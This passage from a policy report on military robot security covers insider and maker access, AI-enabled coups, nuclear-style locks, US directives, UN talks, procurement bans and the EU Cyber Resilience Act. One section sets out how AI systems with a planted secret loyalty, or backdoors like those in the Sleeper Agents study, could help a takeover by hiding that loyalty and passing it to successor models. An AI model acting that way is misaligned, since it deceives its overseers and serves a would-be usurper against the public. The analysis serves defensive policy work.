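The threat from military robots described in the 2020 crime study has emerged only indirectly. Criminals and terrorists now have armed drones, but they mostly made them from civilian models. A larger military robot, such as an armed ground vehicle, would still give a gang a weapon it cannot build, and the number of these vehicles near the front is growing.

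### The operator and the maker

Brandão told Hart that he worried less about terrorists than about police and intelligence agencies exploiting weaknesses in robots. People with lawful access can do harm that a thief cannot, because the robot's defences are designed to let them in.

An operator who turns a drone on a forbidden target already has the password and radio needed to control it. Until recently, one pilot flew one small drone, which limited the damage. Software that lets a pilot direct several drones at once raises that limit. So does access to a fleet's control server, where one disloyal administrator could take control of the fleet's weapons, much as the attacker of Maroochy Shire's sewage system took control of its pumps.

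The maker's access lasts longer, through updates and remote services. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that the thieves then found that someone had locked the machines remotely. This helped the owner, but it also meant that the tractors worked only as long as whoever controlled the lock allowed it. Ukrainian drone crews faced a similar dependence when someone limited the speed of their Starshield terminals.

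A buyer can reduce this risk by holding its own keys for approving updates, so that no update from the maker installs without the buyer's signature. The buyer then has to test each update, which takes skilled people. In wartime, testing also delays fixes that may be urgent, such as a new frequency pattern to get past an enemy jammer.

### A leader whose robots do not refuse

Anyone seizing or keeping power by force has usually needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the soldiers and officials a coup depends on.

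They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy AI systems, including military robots, that are openly loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could plant a secret loyalty, which the systems would hide until it was time to act on it. Or a few people could gain exclusive use of AI capable enough to plan the takeover, write the cyberattacks and win over the public for them. A coup might not need many robots, since small forces have succeeded before when the rest of the army did not intervene.

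Replacing human commanders with copies of one AI model could make it much less likely that any unit refuses an order. Suppose that a plan needs 20 commanders and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that none refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If copies of one AI model run all 20 units, they are likely to decide alike (a common-mode failure), and the chance that none refuses could be close to 90%. Real commanders also influence each other, so the 12% figure is too low, but a refusal should still be more likely with human commanders.

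A secret loyalty is the hardest of these dangers to rule out. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained backdoors into language models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them. The MuTRAP experiment put a similar backdoor into a robot's planner. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems may soon help to build their successors, and that one with a secret loyalty could pass it on. A government could then receive compromised robots even from an honest supplier.

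Auditors have had some success at finding hidden goals in AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with one and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data. The planted goal was much simpler than a plan for a coup, and an army that buys a finished product from a contractor may have as little access as the team that failed.

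There are reasonable objections to the coup argument. Today's military robots depend on people to charge, load, repair and mostly steer them, and those people can refuse. Other forces would have their own AI. Soldiers have also joined many coups and massacres, so human refusal is a less reliable safeguard than the Moscow example suggests.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. If this worked, it would reverse the calculation about 20 commanders, because a model that refused unlawful orders 99% of the time would stop all 20 units at once. But a commander could retrain the model or deceive it about the facts, and an enemy could try to persuade it that a lawful order was unlawful. Robocurve's tests, in which models refused few dangerous tasks, suggest that models are far from refusing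 99% of unlawful orders.

Besides refusal by the AI itself, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. They also advise sharing powerful AI more widely, though every additional user could misuse it or have it stolen. The case for acting is strongest before armies depend on military robots, since a leader who already commands them has little reason to accept limits.

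### Locks borrowed from nuclear weapons

Armed forces have faced a version of this problem since the 1950s. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for US nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies. These locks keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that its guards do not hold. Later types disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A thief allowed ten attempts at a six-digit code would have one chance in 100,000 of guessing it.

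US nuclear forces also follow a two-person rule, under which nobody may handle or launch a weapon alone. If one officer in 1,000 were willing to misuse a weapon, and each officer's willingness were independent of the other's, both officers would be willing in only one pair in a million.

Every such lock can also stop an authorized launch. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" problem, because the weapon must always work on a valid order and never without one. Countries have settled it differently. The BBC reported in 2007 that until 1998 Royal Air Force crews could arm Britain's nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's, without entering a code.

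Locks protect drones less well than nuclear weapons because drone parts are easier to replace. The Donetsk workshop routinely swaps boards and firmware, whereas a thief who cannot open a nuclear weapon's lock cannot easily build a new weapon around it. A code on a $2,000 drone therefore protects it mainly from casual thieves and rogue operators, unless the designers put the lock inside the warhead's fuse. Even then, the captor can replace the warhead. Locks work better on more expensive and specialised robots.

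In battle, the code has to reach the crew through the same jamming that cuts command links. If the code arrived for 95% of launches and a second approver's connection worked for 90%, only about 86% of launches could go ahead. Crews can store codes beforehand, but an enemy who overruns their position may then capture the codes too.

Two-person approval is easy to arrange before take-off but difficult near the target. A drone that loses its link on the final approach has only seconds left to fly, so a second person would have to judge the target in that time or earlier. An army might reasonably require a second approval to unlock a whole fleet, or to use any armed robot inside its own country, and let one pilot decide on single shots at the front.

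A geographic limit disarms a robot outside a set area, which would be useful against both a coup and a staged attack. Europol notes that even civil drones have no standard rules for such limits. In battle the front line moves, and a unit that retreats could find its weapons disarmed. The drone also has to know where it is, so spoofed location signals could disarm it over the enemy or keep it armed over a neutral country. A timer that disarms the warhead after the planned flight time avoids that weakness, though it helps little if the drone strays early.

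Wiping a robot's memory when someone opens its case, or when it loses contact for too long, keeps a captor from extracting shared keys and the targeting software. But crashes and hard landings can look like tampering, so some robots would erase themselves while their owners still needed them. Wiping the navigation log would also destroy evidence that could clear the owner if a captured drone is used in a staged attack. A designer could erase the keys and encrypt the log so that only the owner can read it, but other governments would then have to trust the owner's account of what it contains or be given the key to the log.

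None of these locks restrains whoever holds the codes. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the two-person rule applies only to the people who carry out the order. To guard against a leader, a state would have to divide the codes among separate institutions, so that, for example, any three of five could unlock armed robots for use at home. The delay would matter little in most cases, because a government seldom needs armed robots at home within minutes. It would matter more during an invasion, but a leader planning a coup could exploit an exception for invasions by declaring one.

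## Rules, tests and purchasing decisions meant to keep control

Codes, tamper protection and second approvals cost money and can get in the way in battle, so armies and manufacturers are unlikely to add them unless a law, a superior or a customer insists. Directive 3000.09, the US rule on autonomy in weapons, is the most detailed public attempt to require such safeguards.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

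The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text, requires designers to give a weapon tamper protection and cybersecurity that match the harm "unauthorized parties" could do by interfering with it. Any AI in the weapon must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Once the weapon is in use, the armed service that owns it must watch for changes that call for new tests. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys, enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain.

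That list covers most of the ways an enemy could attack a military robot. But the directive sets no numerical limits on, for example, the position error a spoofer may cause or the number of false targets. It refers to other Pentagon standards for the details, so its effect depends largely on the officials who apply it.

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both approvals, the research chief signs the first, and the acquisition chief signs the second. They check the security design and whether testers allowed for enemy action. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, its targets or the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military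 need.

Many weapons do not need this senior review. A drone that follows a target its pilot has marked counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt, as are supervised systems that shoot down incoming drones over a base. Both must still meet the design and testing requirements. The directive does not cover unarmed machines, such as a Vision 60 on an ordinary patrol, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, which arguably include many FPV drones.

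The 2012 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 had a separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons that lost contact with their operators. The 2023 version has no such rule and relies on its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

A weapon must also finish its attack within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. This helps guard against a drone straying by accident, but like any geographic limit, it can fail if someone spoofs the drone's position.

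The directive is meant to make weapons do what their commanders intend. It requires commanders to obey the law of war, but it creates no technical barrier to stop those who don't.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. It had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. By early December no new version appeared to be public.

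The Pentagon may have changed Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, without announcing it. It must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but it does not have to tell the public. In 2023, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with reviews under the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

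Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires the Pentagon to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that US forces depend on. This rule would protect American units from the kind of remote limit that slowed Ukraine's Starshield terminals.

A maker that cannot intervene in a system also cannot stop its misuse. How much control makers should have over military use was already in dispute. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

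Senator Ruben Gallego raised a different danger in a letter to the defence secretary a week after the order. He argued that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied soldiers or civilians, and that the host country might then restrict US bases or flights (Gallego, 2026). He cited no such case, but the idea is plausible, since Latvia's defence minister lost his job over two stray drones that hit empty oil tanks.

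Michael Horowitz, who helped to write the earlier policies, was less worried. He told Breaking Defense that the order contained "a lot more continuity here than change". In early November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. His phrase is close to the 2023 wording, but it does not indicate what security requirements a new text might include.

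An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives some evidence of how officials treat the existing guidance. The office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The auditors were checking compliance with a 2021 memo rather than Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody would know when a weapon had stopped resisting interference.

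Congress could put firmer requirements into law. In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill on design and safety requirements for these weapons.

### The talks in Geneva

The directive binds only the United States. The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

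The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

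Hacking has been a small part of these talks. In 2019 the treaty's members adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, a state that develops or buys a weapon should consider, among other things, "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing" and the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapon. The principles are not binding and set no minimum standard.

The working draft that the expert group has discussed since then is mostly about human judgement and control, with limits on a weapon's targets, area and time of operation. A duty to keep human control would implicitly cover hacking, because the owner of a hijacked drone has lost control of it. But a state could formally meet such a duty with a drone that accepts unauthenticated commands.

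A specific security rule would be hard to enforce because inspectors would need to examine the weapon's software. An army has good reason to refuse, since the examination would show a rival where the weapon is weak. States could more easily agree on how their own testers should work, or share warnings about flaws in commercial parts that many of them use.

### What testers found in the Army's battlefield software

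A rule that requires secure software works only if someone tests the software and has the power to reject it. A US Army case from 2025 shows how this works and how little of it outsiders usually see.

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is software that brings together maps, sensor data, messages and orders for commanders. An army could send orders to its robots through a system like it. Anduril, a defence company, led the team that built the prototype under a contract of about $100 million, which the US Army awarded in July 2025. Its partners included Palantir and Microsoft.

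On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, rated the prototype as very high risk in an internal memo, which Breaking Defense and Reuters reported a month later. He wrote that the Army could not verify that the software was secure, that any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that no log recorded what users did. One outside supplier's application had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

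Chiulli found that NGC2 checked who its users were but not what each one was allowed to do. The same gap exposed Unitree's robots through the company's cloud service. An enemy who captured a soldier's logged-in tablet might have been able to read the whole division's data, and nobody could have worked out afterwards what the enemy had read.

The Army said it had since mitigated the critical problems. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of the normal process for finding and fixing flaws. Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot of the programme. Palantir said testers had found no vulnerabilities in its platform.

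These replies don't contradict the memo. Prototypes usually have flaws, and the process caught these before the Army relied on the software in war. But the claim that the Army has fixed them comes from the Army and the companies, and no similar follow-up assessment seems to be public.

Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon developers have had to treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-written change to security- or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which models they used, which could let a buyer who later learns that a model had a backdoor trace the affected software.

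Three weeks later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approvals to connect tested systems to military networks should take days or weeks, and legal reviews ten days. Officials must accept another service's test results for the same use, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

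The memo counts delay as a risk too, because troops under drone attack are in danger while they wait for a turret. Reusing test results also saves scarce testers' time, but a flaw that one tester misses can then reach every service. If four services tested independently and each had a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw, all four would miss it only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). If three of them relied on the first, the chance would be 20%. The true difference is smaller because real testers tend to overlook the same things. A sensible compromise would be to accept the earlier safety results but have a second team attack the software.

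### Buying by country of origin

A buyer can also refuse whole categories of product. In 2019 Congress barred the US armed forces from buying Chinese drones. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all new foreign-made drones to its list of equipment that threatens national security, along with foreign-made critical components such as flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors.

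Equipment that transmits by radio needs the commission's approval to be sold in the United States, so the listing keeps new models off the market. People can still fly drones they already own, and shops can still sell models approved earlier. In January 2026 the commission exempted, for the rest of the year, drones that the Pentagon had vetted and those with enough American content.

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, stood to lose the most from the listing. A December 2024 law gave US agencies a year to audit its products. DJI repeatedly asked for the audit, but no agency carried it out. In February 2026 it asked a federal appeals court to overturn the listing, arguing that the commission had exceeded its authority and shown no evidence of a threat.

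In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon could keep DJI on its list of Chinese military companies. He rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments, including that the Chinese Communist Party owned or controlled the company, but accepted that DJI contributes to China's defence industry.

Defenders of the ban can make their case without finding a flaw in DJI's current firmware, because an audit of that firmware can't guarantee that later versions will be safe. A manufacturer can update every drone's firmware overnight, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

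Critics reply that American robots can be just as easy to hack. The Vision 60, which accepts commands without authentication, is made by a US company. DJI's code has had serious flaws too. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum reported 16 in 2023, some of which could crash a drone in flight, and DJI fixed them. A buyer who looked only at the country of origin would have missed all of these flaws.

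The two sides are mostly arguing about different attackers:

| Threat | Ban on foreign makers | Inspecting the code | Buyer approves each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses a flaw | No help | Helps if inspectors find the flaw | No help, and may delay the fix |
| The maker sends a harmful update | Helps only against foreign makers | No help with later updates | Helps if the buyer tests the update |
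| The maker hides a backdoor before sale | Helps only against foreign makers | Helps sometimes | No help |

The second threat is serious enough that an army facing China should avoid Chinese drones, even without proof of a backdoor. The case is weaker for a farmer or a fire brigade, and a ban that covers drones from allied countries is harder to justify on these grounds. Ukraine's trouble with Starshield, however, came from its closest supplier. Control over updates, which Trump's order requires for military AI, protects against a maker in any country.

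### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network, wherever they are made. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively using, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

From then on, makers must assess their products' risks, ship them with secure default settings, control who can access them, protect their commands from tampering and fix flaws for a stated support period. The lawnmower, window cleaner and exoskeleton that researchers broke into in 2026 would have trouble meeting those requirements. Makers must also have a way to receive reports of flaws, which Hypershell refused to provide. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

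The act leaves gaps for the systems most relevant here. It does not apply to products made exclusively for defence or national security, and cars come under separate rules. The Vision 60 might be covered if Ghost Robotics sells it to civilian security teams in Europe. Products sold before December 2027 only have to meet the reporting duty unless the maker changes them substantially, so millions of robots could stay as they are. Makers may carry out the assessment themselves for most products.

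The reporting duty is also narrow. The Vision 60's flaws would not have triggered it, because INCIBE recorded no known attacks on the robot. An army that found and secretly exploited a flaw in a foreign robot might leave no evidence for the maker to report.

### How long a certificate stays true

A maker assesses a product against the act when it goes on sale, and again only after a substantial change. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that AI makes this check worthless within weeks. A product must have no known exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, but an AI agent may find one the following week even though the product hasn't changed.

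He thinks the act can cope with more flaws, because makers may fix the most dangerous first, but he sees no such remedy for how quickly exploits now appear. He cites a compilation of 3,549 flaws and the exploits written for them, in which the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. A median of zero means that attackers had a working exploit for at least half of that year's flaws in the compilation by the day of publication.

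A simple model shows when he would be right. If people or AI agents find new exploitable flaws in a product at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance that nobody has found one after t years is e^(−rt):

| New flaws found per year | No new flaw after a month | No new flaw after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 82% |
| 2 | 85% | 14% |
| 10 | 43% | less than 0.01% |

If people discover ten flaws a year in a product, a statement that it has no known flaws is more likely false than true after 25 days. This rate is an assumption, and it may be low for a robot that few people study. AI raises the rate, and would raise it most for products that nobody previously had time to examine.

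However, the act also requires makers to keep fixing flaws, and how quickly the fixes reach robots matters more than the age of the certificate. If r flaws become known each year and each fix takes T years to reach the robots, the chance that a product has at least one known, unfixed flaw at a given moment is 1 − e^(−rT). At ten flaws a year, that chance is 92% if a fix takes 90 days, 32% if it takes two weeks and 3% if it takes one day. Makers can also use AI to find and repair flaws. Fast fixes still leave owners exposed to an attacker who found a flaw first and told nobody.

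The one-time check is also more useful than Mayoral-Vilches suggests. Many of the worst robot flaws of 2025 and 2026 were missing logins and shared passwords, which a competent tester can find in an afternoon. Denying certificates only to robots with those flaws would have prevented several of the attacks, even if the check missed every subtle error.

Mayoral-Vilches's own remedy is to make the check continuous by running an AI defender, called the Robot Immune System, on the product. He tested it on two robots, a humanoid and a lawnmower. The defender contained attacks that had fully compromised the robots without it.

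This is evidence that such a defender can work on a real machine, but two robots are a small sample, and it is easy to do better than an undefended robot. Owners would want to know how the defender compares with repairing the robot's known flaws, which might be cheaper. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells the Robot Immune System, so the company gains if regulators require continuous AI defence. His legal argument does not depend on the product, but the claim that this kind of product is the answer needs an independent test.

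Such a test should include attacks on the defender itself. The defender needs deep access to the robot to block a harmful command, and anyone who took over the defender would have that access too.
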